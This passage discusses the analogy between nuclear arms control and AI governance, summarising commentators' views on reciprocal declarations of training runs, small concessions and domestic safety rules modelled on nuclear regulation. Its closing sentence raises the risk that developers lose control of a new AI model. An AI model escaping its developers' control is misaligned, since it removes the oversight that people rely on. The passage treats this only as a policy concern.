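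The comparison is easiest to defend as a source of warnings, because a warning requires less similarity between the two cases than a blueprint does. Daley, who proposed that the United States and China declare their large training runs to each other, takes only warnings from arms control. For example, quarrels over inspections continued after the technical problem behind them was resolved. People can watch for the same thing in AI talks without assuming that an AI model is like a bomb.

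McNamara answers the critics differently, saying that both sides have interpreted arms control too narrowly. A broader interpretation includes ideas that do not depend on counting weapons, such as small reciprocal concessions. OpenAI suggests that the closest parallel may instead be the early Cold War as a whole, when several new technologies changed strategy at once. Hatz points out that comparisons have already shifted from the discoveries of the 1940s towards later treaties and regulation, and that AI may change faster than researchers can find the right comparison.

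Hatz found the most optimism about domestic safety rules. The operator of a nuclear power station has to show that it is safe before running it, and regulators could ask the same of an AI developer. A country can adopt either rule without a rival's consent. In their podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. But nuclear regulators have decades of accident records and well-understood physics to draw on, while nobody can yet calculate the chance that developers will lose control of a new AI model.
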